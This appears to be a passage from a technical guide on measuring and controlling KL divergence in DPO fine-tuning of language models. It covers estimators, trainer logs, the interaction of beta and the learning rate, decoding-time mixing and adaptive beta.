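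| A, A | 0.54 | 0.770 | 0.233 | 0.388 |
| A, B | 0.36 | 0.365 | 0.059 | 0.388 |
| B, then either | 0.10 | −1.609 | 2.391 | 0.368 |
| Expected value | | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.006 |

All three estimators have the right expected value. With a single response, the per-position estimator gives almost exactly the right answer, while the other two are very noisy. The remaining variation in the per-position estimate comes from the first token, which determines what the policy does next.

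Schulman's form barely reduces the noise in this example, but its performance depends heavily on the policy's distance from the reference. For a one-token response with reference probabilities (0.5, 0.5), its standard deviation is about 150 times smaller than that of the plain average when the policy is (0.55, 0.45), but about 10 times larger when the policy is (0.99, 0.01). A covariance formula that Amini and colleagues prove implies that the added term reduces the variance only if the variance of $r$ is less than twice the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. Far from the reference, a few rare responses have values of $r$ so large that this condition fails.

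Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on a GPT-2 model they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. They sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 short prompts. The table gives the estimated KL in nats and its standard deviation, averaged over the prompts.

| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 10 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Schulman | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
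| Per-position | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The per-position estimator roughly halved the variance, about as much as doubling the number of responses would. The gain is much smaller than in the two-token example because most of the remaining variation comes from differences between the sampled responses.

Schulman's form was much noisier than the plain average and about half a nat too low. The noise came from negative reviews, which were rare under the trained policy but likely under the original model. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability. A sample that missed some of these reviews would have the same effect, because the two estimates differ on the same responses by exactly the average of $r$ minus 1. The difference of −0.48 implies that $r$ averaged about 0.52 in the sample instead of 1. At the larger divergences common in DPO, $r$ is close to zero for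 almost every sampled response, so Schulman's form can be almost 1 nat too low.

Applying Schulman's form to each token and summing the results also gives an unbiased estimate, usually a less extreme one because the probability ratio for a single token is closer to 1. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* documents a function that does this. It warns that the result estimates neither direction of KL if the tokens were not sampled from the distribution the formula assumes. Running the function on a preference dataset therefore does not measure realized divergence.

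The estimators take nearly the same amount of compute. All of them need the policy to generate the responses and both models to score them. The per-position estimator also needs every next-token probability from both models. Using these probabilities takes less arithmetic than producing them, but storing them for a 300-token response with a vocabulary of 150,000 takes about 180 megabytes per model at 32-bit precision. Processing a few positions at a time avoids storing them all at once.

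| Estimator | Bias | Variance | Extra cost after scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Moderate | Negligible |
| Schulman, whole response | None in theory, often low in practice at high KL | Very low near the reference, potentially unbounded far from it | Negligible |
| Per-position | None | Never higher than plain | A sum over the vocabulary at each position |

The per-position estimator is best when the developer has all the next-token probabilities. Otherwise, the plain average is safer than Schulman's whole-response form for a DPO run that may have moved far.

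### Units and direction

A KL of 1 nat per token over 300 tokens is 300 nats per response. Papers report both units, sometimes without making clear which. The RLHF objective penalizes the divergence of the whole response, so the budget should be in nats per response unless the developer states otherwise.

Per-token figures help compare tasks with different response lengths. The 8-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues used for 24-token continuations is about 0.33 nats per token. The DPO summarizers that Song and colleagues measured at 45 and 69 nats had moved by at least 0.85 and 1.3 nats per token, since their summaries had at most 53 tokens. But per-token figures can miss movement, because if the policy's responses double in length while the KL per token stays the same, the KL per response doubles.

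The two ways to calculate a per-token average can give very different results. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and a log-ratio of 10 nats, and another has 300 tokens and a log-ratio of 30 nats. Dividing the total log-ratio by the total number of tokens gives 0.13 nats per token. Averaging the two responses' per-token values, 1 and 0.1, gives 0.55. Only the first figure gives the average log-ratio per response when multiplied by the average response length.

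The names of the two directions are also unreliable. Hu (2025), in *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods*, calls the usual penalty between policy and reference the "reverse" KL. Kruzhilov calls KL(policy || reference) the "forward" KL, but in an appendix uses the same word for a correction based on KL(reference || policy). It is safer to ignore the label and check which model generated the responses. For KL(policy || reference), the policy must have generated them.

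The same check prevents a common coding error in Schulman's form, which is to invert $r$. In this form, $r$ is the reference's probability divided by the policy's, the inverse of the ratio in the plain estimator. Inverting it changes the expected result in the (0.9, 0.1) example from 0.37 nats to 0.27, but every term is still non-negative, so the output would not look wrong.

### What trainers log

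TRL is a widely used open-source library for training language models, including with DPO. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation page does not list KL divergence from the reference model among the metrics that TRL's trainer records. Thinking Machines describes a similar set of metrics for its DPO trainer: loss, accuracy, margin, and the average rewards of the chosen and rejected responses.

These metrics all describe the responses in the preference dataset. In the invented example from the first section, training lowered the log-probability of the chosen response from −40 to −45 and that of the rejected response from −38 to −60. With a beta of 0.1, the trainer would log a chosen reward of −0.5, a rejected reward of −2.2, a reward margin of 1.7, an accuracy of 1 and a loss of 0.17.

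| Metric | What a developer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected rewards | Whether training has made each kind of response more or less likely. Dividing by beta converts them to log-ratios in nats. |
| Reward margin | How far the policy has separated the pairs. Dividing by beta gives the average $\Delta$. |
| Accuracy | The share of pairs with a positive margin, however small or large. |
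| Loss | How well the policy fits the preference labels at the chosen beta. |
| Chosen and rejected log-probabilities | The same changes as the rewards, but without subtracting the reference. |
| Entropy | Whether the model's next-token predictions on the dataset's text are becoming narrower. |

The rewards are the most informative because they show how the margin grew. According to Hugging Face, DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely rather than by making chosen ones more likely. If both rewards fall steeply, the policy is moving probability to other responses. The log does not record which responses these are or how unlikely they are under the reference model.

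A developer should also check the scale of these numbers before converting them to nats. A sample output from Thinking Machines shows a chosen reward of 0.0536, a rejected reward of 0.0322 and a margin of 0.0021. The guide defines the margin as the difference between the two rewards, but the margin shown is about a tenth of that difference. If a run updates its reference, the logged rewards then measure movement from the newer reference.

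### When the chosen log-ratio approximates a KL divergence

The average chosen log-ratio, which is the chosen reward divided by beta, sometimes approximates minus the reference-to-policy KL. By definition,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The approximation therefore works if the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference. This is most plausible when the developer made the reference by fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and computes the average on held-out pairs. The policy may have adjusted to the particular responses in the training pairs, so an average over those pairs may not reflect how it treats new samples.

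The chosen log-ratio alone does not estimate the reference-to-policy KL when the reference generated both responses and a judge picked the better one, because the chosen responses are then better than the reference's typical output. In the two-response example with the policy at (0.9, 0.1), suppose the judge always prefers the first response. The chosen log-ratio is 0.59 and the rejected one is −1.61. The KL is 0.51, so the estimate should be −0.51, and the chosen log-ratio has the wrong sign. The average of the two log-ratios is −0.51, because the chosen and rejected responses together are an ordinary sample from the reference. With data of this kind, a developer should average the chosen and rejected rewards and divide by beta to estimate minus the KL.

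Neither shortcut is reliable for a public dataset whose responses came from other models. A positive average is a clear sign that the estimate has failed, because minus a KL divergence cannot be positive. For example, both rewards in the Thinking Machines output are positive.

Even a perfect estimate of KL(reference || policy) can miss most of the divergence measured by KL(policy || reference). Suppose the policy moves half its probability to a response that the reference would produce once in a billion samples, and halves the probability of everything else. KL(reference || policy) is 0.69 nats, because the reference almost never produces the new response, but KL(policy || reference) is 9.7 nats. DPO can cause this shift without changing the margins in the dataset, so checking a run against a divergence budget requires samples from the policy.

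### Runs with the same loss and different divergence

Kruzhilov compared pairs of DPO runs that had almost the same loss but moved very different distances from the reference model. Both runs in the main pair trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, for six epochs. One used a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and the other a beta of 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0005. The results are averages over four random seeds.

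| Measurement after six epochs | Beta 0.01, learning rate 0.001 | Beta 0.02, learning rate 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation DPO loss | 0.5210 | 0.5219 |
| KL per token (nats) | 0.814 | 0.278 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| IFEval, strict prompt accuracy | 78.2% | 79.8% |

AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4-turbo and corrects for answer length. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The run with three times the KL scored about 14 points lower on AlpacaEval 2, with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the judge. This is consistent with overoptimization, but two settings are not enough to show that the extra divergence caused the difference.

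The losses match because the DPO loss depends on beta and the margin only through their product. A margin of 100 with a beta of 0.01 gives the same loss, about 0.31, as a margin of 50 with a beta of 0.02. The learning rates made the two runs approach the same product. Kruzhilov used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose step size is proportional to the learning rate times the gradient. Each step therefore increases the margin roughly in proportion to the learning rate times $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, and the learning rate times beta was the same in both runs.

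At first, the two margins grew at about the same rate, so the run with the larger beta had the larger $\beta\Delta$ and the lower loss. Its updates then shrank sooner, and the other run caught up in $\beta\Delta$ by reaching about twice the margin. From the end of the first epoch, the validation losses differed by at most about 0.005.

Kruzhilov repeated the comparison with other models and datasets, using one seed for each pair.

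| Dataset and model | Betas compared | Largest difference in validation loss | Ratio of KL divergences |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.003 | About 10 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.008 | 6.2–8.0 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 and 0.015 | 0.030 | 1.8–3.1 |

The HelpSteer3 ratio is less certain than it looks because the run with the larger beta had barely moved. Its first KL estimate was slightly negative, so Kruzhilov calculated the ratio only from the third epoch. The two runs ended at 0.085 and 0.008 nats per token, or about 26 and 2.5 nats for a 300-token response, so one could still exceed a budget while the other stayed far below it. The loss curves on HH-RLHF did not coincide, which shows that runs with the same product of beta and learning rate can have different losses.

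These experiments used SGD, but most DPO developers use AdamW, which rescales each update and cancels much of beta's effect on the step size. With AdamW, the same pairs of settings would probably not produce such close loss curves. The loss still depends only on $\beta\Delta$, so comparing losses between runs with different betas is unsafe with any optimizer. The same paper also finds that lowering beta does not always increase the KL.

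Subtracting the initial loss (ln 2) and dividing by beta removes the most misleading part of the comparison. This changes the final UltraFeedback losses from 0.5210 and 0.5219 to about −17.2 and −8.6. Kruzhilov proposes training on this rescaled loss, which has the same minimum as DPO, but a developer can also calculate it from the logs of a standard run. The rescaled loss still measures the margin, not the KL. A margin about twice as large went with three times the KL on UltraFeedback and ten times on HelpSteer3, so there is no fixed conversion between them.

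### A monitoring schedule and its cost

Since neither the loss nor the rewards can replace samples from the policy, the practical question is how often to sample. Quality can peak early in the first epoch, so the checks should be closer together at the start. For a one-epoch run, a reasonable schedule is:

| When | What to measure | Approximate compute, as a share of one training epoch |
|---|---|---|
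| Before training | All log-ratios should be zero | 0.2% |
| At every logging step | Rewards and margins divided by beta | None |
| After 2, 5, 10, 15, 25, 35, 50, 65, 80 and 100% of the data | KL from 256 prompts with one response each | 1.6% in total |
| At three checkpoints that the developer might keep | KL from 256 prompts with eight responses each | 3.8% in total |

These shares are for a dataset the size of UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 training pairs, and sampled responses about as long as those in the dataset. One unit of compute is one forward pass over a response. Full training takes about four units per response, three for the policy's forward and backward passes and one for the reference's forward pass, or eight per pair. Measuring KL takes about three units per response, one to generate it and two to score it. A check with 2,048 responses therefore uses about 6,100 units,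 or 1.3% of the 490,000 used in an epoch of training.

The checks take a larger share of running time because a model generates text one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently. Kruzhilov reports that one epoch on UltraFeedback with Qwen3-4B took about 15.5 hours. If generating a response takes five times as long as scoring it, a 2,048-response check would take roughly half an hour, and the whole schedule would add about 13% to the training time. A larger dataset reduces this share because the checks still take the same total time.

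With the standard deviations assumed earlier, a quick check has an interval of about ±2.2 nats, which is precise enough to follow a run with a 30-nat budget until it gets close to the limit. The developer should compare the upper end of the interval with the budget and run the larger check when the two are close. The same measurements can drive a controller that adjusts beta during training, but a controller needs them much more often.

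## Setting beta and the learning rate

Developers usually treat beta as the control on how far DPO moves a model, with a larger beta keeping the policy closer to the reference. The theory supports this reading for a fully trained model. If a share $p$ of judges prefers the chosen response in a pair, the DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta)=p$, which gives

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

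When 73% of judges prefer the chosen response, the log-odds of that preference are about 1, so the best margin is 10 nats at a beta of 0.1 and 100 nats at 0.01. But real runs have a limited number of steps, and beta also affects how quickly the margin grows, so lowering beta can reduce the divergence instead of increasing it.

### How beta changes the size of an update

The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is

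$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\Delta}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Its size is the strength of the push described in the first section. Beta appears twice, so raising it has two effects. The beta in front makes every push stronger, while the one inside the sigmoid makes the push fade sooner as the margin grows. The table gives the strength at several margins.

| Margin (nats) | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.01 |
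|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.0048 |
| 31 | 0.0043 | 0.0042 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.0027 |

The run with the larger beta starts with a gradient weight ten times as large, but that weight is close to zero by the time the margin reaches 100 nats. At that margin, the run with the smaller beta still has more than half of its initial weight. The smaller-beta run will end with the larger margin only if training lasts long enough.

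Kruzhilov checked the effect of the factor of beta in the DPO gradient by logging the gradient's average size at the start of DPO runs. The average size was proportional to beta, to within about 2%, over a twentyfold range of beta.

In IPO, beta's effect on the first updates depends on how the code scales the loss. With the form given earlier, $(\beta\Delta-1)^2$, the initial gradient with respect to $\Delta$ has magnitude $2\beta$. With the original form, $(\Delta-1/(2\beta))^2$, the magnitude is $1/\beta$, so lowering beta makes the first updates larger. A learning rate that suits one loss may be far too high or too low for another.

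### A sweep in which KL rises and then falls

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with 14 values of beta on HelpSteer3, a public dataset with about 36,000 training pairs. The runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights. They lasted six epochs and used plain SGD with the same learning rate schedule, peaking at 0.0002. The table shows six of the 14 settings, each measured at the run's best checkpoint on validation pairs.

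| Beta | KL per token (nats) | Mean validation margin (nats) | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.042 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 0.353 | 28 | 4 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 4 |
| 0.075 | 0.066 | 22 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 1 |

The KL was highest at a beta of 0.0025 to 0.003 and lower at smaller and larger values. Interpolating between the settings suggests that a beta of about 0.1 would have given the same KL as 0.0005, so a developer could not have inferred the KL from beta alone.

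Above the peak, lowering beta increased divergence, consistent with the textbook reading. Between 0.01 and 0.075, KL was roughly proportional to $1/\beta$, so halving beta about doubled the divergence. The sweep therefore shows that beta can control realized divergence in this range, and most DPO runs use betas in or near it. Kruzhilov did not compare output quality across the sweep, so it does not show which beta gives the best output.

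### Where training stops

A simple model explains the shape. Suppose a preference pair stops having a noticeable effect once its push falls below a tolerance $t$. The tolerance stands for everything that ends progress in a real run, including noise in the updates, a decaying learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=t$ gives $1+e^{\beta\Delta}=\beta/t$, so the stopping margin is

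$$\Delta_{\text{stop}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{t}-1\right),\qquad \beta>2t$$

To find the peak, let $v=\beta/t-1$. The slope of the stopping margin with respect to beta is zero when $\log v=1+1/v$, which has the solution $v\approx3.59$. The margin is therefore largest when beta is about $4.6t$, and its value there is about $0.28/t$. This produces three regimes:

- **Beta at or below $2t$.** The push starts at $\beta/2$, which is already no greater than the tolerance, so the margin does not grow. Kruzhilov calls this the dead zone.
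- **Beta between $2t$ and about $4.6t$.** Raising beta increases the stopping margin.
- **Beta above about $4.6t$.** Raising beta reduces the stopping margin, as the textbook reading predicts.

In the HelpSteer3 sweep, the location of the peak implies a tolerance of about 0.0006 and a dead zone below about 0.0012. The formula matches the shape of the measured margins well, but this is not an independent test because Kruzhilov estimated the tolerance from the same sweep. The formula is much worse at predicting the size of the margins, giving about 430 nats at a beta of 0.0025, where the measured mean is 152.

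The policy still moves in the dead zone. At a beta of 0.001, it moved 0.353 nats per token, or about 106 nats over a 300-token response, so choosing a tiny beta is not a safe way to stay within a budget.

### The learning rate as a control on divergence

A higher learning rate turns the same gradient into a larger change in the margin. Kruzhilov's equations for a single pair show how this interacts with beta, if the margin's sensitivity to the model's parameters stays constant. Let $s$ be the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far, multiplied by the square of that sensitivity. Under SGD the margin then follows

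$$\frac{d\Delta}{ds}=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta+\frac{e^{\beta\Delta}-1}{\beta}=\beta s$$

The table gives the solution for two invented values of $s$. The second value could come from a learning rate four times as high or from training four times as long.

| Beta | Margin at $s$ = 10,000 | Margin at $s$ = 40,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 20 | 4.0 times |
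| 0.01 | 44 | 131 | 3.0 times |
| 0.03 | 69 | 117 | 1.7 times |
| 0.1 | 46 | 60 | 1.3 times |
| 0.3 | 23 | 27 | 1.2 times |

The hump appears here without any tolerance, because a run with a small beta runs out of steps. The higher learning rate moves the peak to a smaller beta, so a beta below the peak at one learning rate can be above it at another. The learning rate also matters most when beta is small, because with a large beta the pair's gradient has nearly vanished by the end of training and bigger steps add little.

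KL can change more than the margin does, because close to the reference it grows roughly with the square of the change in log-probabilities. In the HelpSteer3 comparison from the previous section, doubling beta and halving the learning rate together reduced the KL about tenfold. The sweep suggests that doubling beta alone would have halved the KL, so halving the learning rate would account for the remaining factor of about five. This estimate is rough, partly because the two runs used a smaller batch than the sweep.

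### What changes with AdamW or a rescaled loss

AdamW removes much of beta's effect on step size because it divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. Multiplying the loss by a constant factor scales both equally, so the factor cancels unless the gradients are so small that the stabilizing constant in the denominator, usually $10^{-8}$, dominates.

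Kruzhilov estimated the beta at which this constant halves the update. At the start of training, that beta was about 0.0000007 for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and 0.00001 for a 2.7B Mamba-2 model on HH-RLHF, and it fell sharply as the gradients grew. In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, policies trained with betas of 0.000001 or less stayed close to the reference, while one trained with a beta of 0.001 clearly moved away from it.

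A developer who uses AdamW and a beta of 0.01 or more is therefore unlikely to see the left side of the hump. Lowering beta should increase the KL until training ends before the pairs reach their stopping margins. Beyond that point, the learning rate and the number of steps should determine how far the policy moves, and lowering beta further should change little. AdamW also partly offsets the shrinking of the gradient later in training, so the SGD formulas above cannot predict the exact margins.

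Kruzhilov's rescaled loss, which subtracts the initial loss and divides by beta, removes the effect on step size directly. Its gradient with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which starts at $-1/2$ for every beta. The same stopping argument gives

$$\Delta_{\text{stop}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-t}{t}$$

For any tolerance below one half, this margin falls steadily as beta rises. As beta approaches zero, however, the loss approaches $-\Delta/2$, which keeps pushing the margin up however large it gets. Kruzhilov found that the zero-beta runs were less stable than the others.

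With SGD, the rescaled loss is equivalent to standard DPO with the learning rate divided by beta. Eight pairs of HelpSteer3 runs with matched learning rates are consistent with this. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 54.7% with the standard loss and 55.5% with the rescaled one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rescaled loss makes tuning easier to interpret but has not been shown to improve quality at a given KL.

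These experiments used only LoRA training, on four models of up to about 4 billion parameters and three datasets. The full sweep with measured KL covered one model, one dataset and one learning rate. It remains unknown whether the peak appears in the same place with full fine-tuning or larger models.

### Which beta gives the best output

Earlier evidence on quality comes from Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained two 7B models, one based on Mistral and the other on Tulu 2, on UltraFeedback for three epochs at each of five betas. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as both judge and opponent.

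| Beta | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 10.5% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | Degenerate output |

The best betas were five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 that earlier developers had used with these models, but the safe range was narrow. For Tulu, halving beta from its best value made the model worse than it had been before DPO, and halving it again made the output unusable.

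The exact best beta is uncertain because a score on 804 prompts has a standard error of roughly 1 percentage point. Mistral's results at betas of 0.01 and 0.02 are indistinguishable. The researchers also chose each run's checkpoint by validation loss, which is a poor guide to output quality, so some betas might have scored better at a different checkpoint.

Liu, Liu and Cohan also measured how often the policy gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, without subtracting the reference's log-probabilities. For Mistral, this share rose from 44% before DPO to 50% at a beta of 0.1, 61% at 0.01 and 70% at 0.005. It kept rising after the win rate started to fall, and for Tulu it reached 68% in the model with degenerate output. Smaller betas also caused large probability changes in more tokens, which the researchers consider a likely source of the instability.

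Tuning beta can change which method performs better in a comparison. In one study, DPO with its best beta outperformed ORPO, a method that needs no reference model, although the ORPO developers had reported the opposite. The study did not measure KL, so its best betas cannot be converted into a divergence budget.

### Capability changes and path dependence

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) tested 13 values of beta from 0.0005 to 0.1 on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B. Each run trained with LoRA and AdamW for 200 steps at a batch size of 4. Fourteen short probes tested logic, arithmetic, formatting, negation and resistance to false claims. A probe's score is the model's length-adjusted log-probability for the correct answer minus that for a wrong one.

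The three models responded differently. Mistral's average logic score was positive only at betas of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. LLaMA-2's logic score was negative at every beta, and Qwen's scores changed smoothly. The evidence is thin for Pollanen's interpretation of the Mistral result as a sharp transition. The logic score averages just three probes, and its positive values ranged from 0.04 to 0.16. When Pollanen repeated the run at a beta of 0.006 with five seeds, the standard deviation was about 0.13. A separate five-seed experiment at 0.01 averaged 0.29, compared with 0.04 in the main sweep. Differences between seeds could therefore account for the whole Mistral pattern.

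On LLaMA-2, a larger DPO margin went with a lower logic score across the 13 betas, with a correlation of −0.91. A developer who picked the beta with the largest margin would have picked one of the worst models for logic. Pollanen also tried learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.0002 on LLaMA-2, below and above the usual 0.00005. The logic score stayed negative at all three betas tested, though with only one seed.

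Pollanen describes a larger beta as more "alignment pressure" and a weaker tie to the reference, whereas the textbook reading is that a larger beta strengthens that tie. Pollanen's description makes sense for the start of an SGD run, when the push on the margin is proportional to beta. It fits Pollanen's own experiments less well because they use AdamW, which cancels most of that effect. Later in the paper, Pollanen suggests that a high beta might constrain the updates, which agrees with the textbook reading.

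The reported margins don't show which policies moved further. Mistral's margin was 1.4 at a beta of 0.0005 and 8.3 at 0.1, but the paper does not specify whether these figures are already multiplied by beta. If they are, the margins in nats were 2,800 and 83, and the order reverses. Without measured KL, it is safest to read the results as being about numerical values of beta and to ignore the word "pressure".

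**Changing beta during a run.** Pollanen tested whether a model's history affects the result by training Mistral either with a beta of 0.01 for 200 steps or with 0.02 for 200 steps and then 0.01 for another 200. Over five seeds, the average logic score was 0.29 for the one-stage runs and −0.12 for the two-stage runs. A paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.032, while a rank-based test gave 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five pairs.

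Pollanen concludes that exposure to a higher beta causes lasting damage. But the two-stage runs trained for twice as long, and the experiment did not include a run of 400 steps at a constant beta of 0.01. Longer training could have caused the decline by itself.

The DPO gradient gives a stronger reason to expect path dependence, in the other direction. On a pair with one clean label, the gradient increases the margin at every beta. If a run reaches a margin of 100 nats with a beta of 0.01 and the developer then raises beta to 0.1, the gradient falls almost to zero but does not reverse. Contradictory labels can reduce a margin, but a developer generally should not expect a late increase in beta to bring a policy that has exceeded its divergence budget back within it.

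### Approximating another beta without retraining

After training, a developer can move the model's output back towards the reference model's by combining the two models during text generation. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can approximate training with a different beta.

The method starts from the optimum of the RLHF objective, at which the ratio of policy to reference probability is $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Raising this ratio to a power $w$ turns $e^{r/\beta}$ into $e^{wr/\beta}$, which is the factor for a beta of $\beta/w$. The new policy is therefore

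$$\pi_w(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{w}$$

Normalizing this over every possible response would be too expensive, so Liu, Guo and colleagues apply the formula to one token at a time. If $h$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the two models' logits, the scores they give each possible next token before conversion to probabilities, the mixture is

$$\pi_w(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<t})=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(w\,h+(1-w)\,h_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

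A weight of 0 gives the reference policy, and 1 gives the trained policy. If the training beta was 0.1, a weight of 0.5 approximates training with a beta of 0.2. Weights above 1 extrapolate past the trained policy, towards a smaller beta.

The equivalence to a different beta assumes that the trained policy is the exact optimum for its own beta. DPO runs usually stop short of that optimum or drift in directions that the preference data do not constrain. Mixing also shrinks good and bad changes alike. In the three-response example from the first section, the worst policy gave 99.9% of its probability to a response that appeared in no preference pair. Mixing with a weight of 0.5 still leaves that response with about 96%.

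Lowering the divergence requires much weaker assumptions about the policy. For the mixture over whole responses, the derivative of the KL with respect to $w$ is $w$ times the variance of the log-ratio. This cannot be negative, so reducing the weight never raises the KL, however the policy was trained. In the two-response example with a uniform reference and a policy of (0.9, 0.1), a weight of 0.5 gives (0.75, 0.25) and reduces the KL from 0.37 to 0.13 nats. Token-by-token mixing does not have quite the same guarantee, because changing early tokens changes which later ones the model has to predict. A developer can check the result by sampling from the mixture and measuring its KL.

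Liu, Guo and colleagues compared mixtures with retrained models on TL;DR summarization, using a T5-Large model and PaLM 2 as the judge. After DPO training with a beta of 0.1, the win rates of the mixtures and the retrained models were correlated, and both suggested that a larger beta would be better. For models trained with reinforcement learning, mixing suggested that a smaller beta would be better, and retraining confirmed this. Mixtures and retrained models differed more in the accuracy of their probability rankings at mixing weights above 1, and very high weights made the text incoherent.

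Generating from a mixture takes about twice the time and memory, because both models have to run. Averaging the models' weights instead of their logits avoids this but performed worse. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) proposes training a single model to imitate the mixture's next-token probabilities. Another option is to use mixing only to find a promising beta, then retrain at that value.

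### A joint sweep plotted against measured KL

Since beta and the learning rate jointly determine how far a run moves, tuning one with the other fixed can give a misleading optimum. A small grid is more informative:

1. Choose four betas, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, and three learning rates about a factor of three apart, centred on the one in the recipe. This makes 12 runs. Keep the data, optimizer, schedule and number of steps the same.
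2. Save each run at 10, 25, 50 and 100% of the data. Measure every checkpoint's KL from the original reference and its held-out win rate.
3. Plot win rate against KL, marking each point with its beta and learning rate.
4. Remove the points whose KL may exceed the budget, then repeat the best remaining settings with at least three seeds.

If the points fall along one curve, beta and the learning rate are mainly two ways of reaching the same divergence, and the developer can choose the setting whose KL varies least between seeds. If one setting has a consistently higher win rate at the same KL, it improves quality as well as limiting divergence. Reliably detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 2,200 prompts.

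Rafailov and colleagues' Pythia experiments suggest that beta probably affects quality mainly through KL, because a curve in KL alone fit runs with seven different betas fairly well. The experiments above do not isolate the learning rate's effect on quality at a fixed KL.

Mixing can reduce the compute needed for the grid search. A developer can train one run with a fairly small beta, evaluate mixtures at weights between 0 and 1, and concentrate the remaining runs around the best approximate beta. The developer still needs to retrain a model at the final beta, unless they plan to use the mixture itself.

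### Whether the best beta transfers

The best beta for one model is only a starting point for tuning another. Liu, Liu and Cohan trained Mistral and Tulu on the same data and tested them on the same benchmark. A beta of 0.01 was among the best for Mistral but made Tulu perform worse than it had before DPO.

The best beta also depends on the benchmark. Liu, Guo and colleagues retrained Zephyr-7B from the same Mistral model and dataset its developers had used, but with a beta of 0.2 instead of 0.1. The retrained model scored 7.23 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions graded by GPT-4, close to the original's 7.37. It was better at grade-school mathematics and had a higher average across six benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, however, the best betas for this starting model were 0.01 and 0.02. A developer who tunes beta on chat preferences alone may choose a value that makes the model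 somewhat worse at mathematics.

The suitable beta also varies by dataset, because beta reflects both the KL penalty and the reliability of the labels. Kruzhilov shows that if judges' choices are noisy, the beta in the DPO loss equals the weight of the KL penalty divided by the scale of that noise, so noisier labels need a smaller beta for the same penalty.

Even the divergence produced by a given beta varies between training setups. Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback run with a beta of 0.01, described in the previous section, ended at 0.81 nats per token. A Qwen2.5-3B run on HH-RLHF with the same learning rate reached 1.33 with a beta of 0.015, although a larger beta is meant to keep the model closer to the reference. The second run also took about four times as many steps and used a different model and dataset, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the higher divergence.

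## Adjusting beta during training and penalizing measured divergence

A fixed beta does not adjust when the policy diverges further than the developer expected. Some methods change beta during training, while others add a penalty on the divergence. Only a method that measures KL on the policy's own samples can hold a run to a numerical budget, and most methods that adapt beta do not take this measurement.

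### Adjusting beta for each batch

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) argue in *β-DPO* that the best beta depends on how different the two responses in a pair are. In Anthropic-HH, the two are usually similar in quality. They made an easier version of the dataset by replacing the rejected responses with ones from a small Pythia model. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut Pythia-1.4B's win rate from 42% to 33% on the original data, but a higher beta improved the win rate on the easier data.

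β-DPO therefore raises beta for batches with large margins. For each pair it computes $M_i=\beta_0\Delta_i$, where $\beta_0$ is the starting beta, usually 0.1. With $\bar M$ as the batch average, the rule is

$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\bigl[1+\alpha(\bar M-M_0)\bigr]\beta_0,\qquad M_0\leftarrow 0.9\,M_0+0.1\,\bar M$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment and worked best between 0.6 and 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.6 and $M_0$ at 1, beta is 0.13 for a batch with an average of 1.5 and 0.07 for a batch with an average of 0.5.

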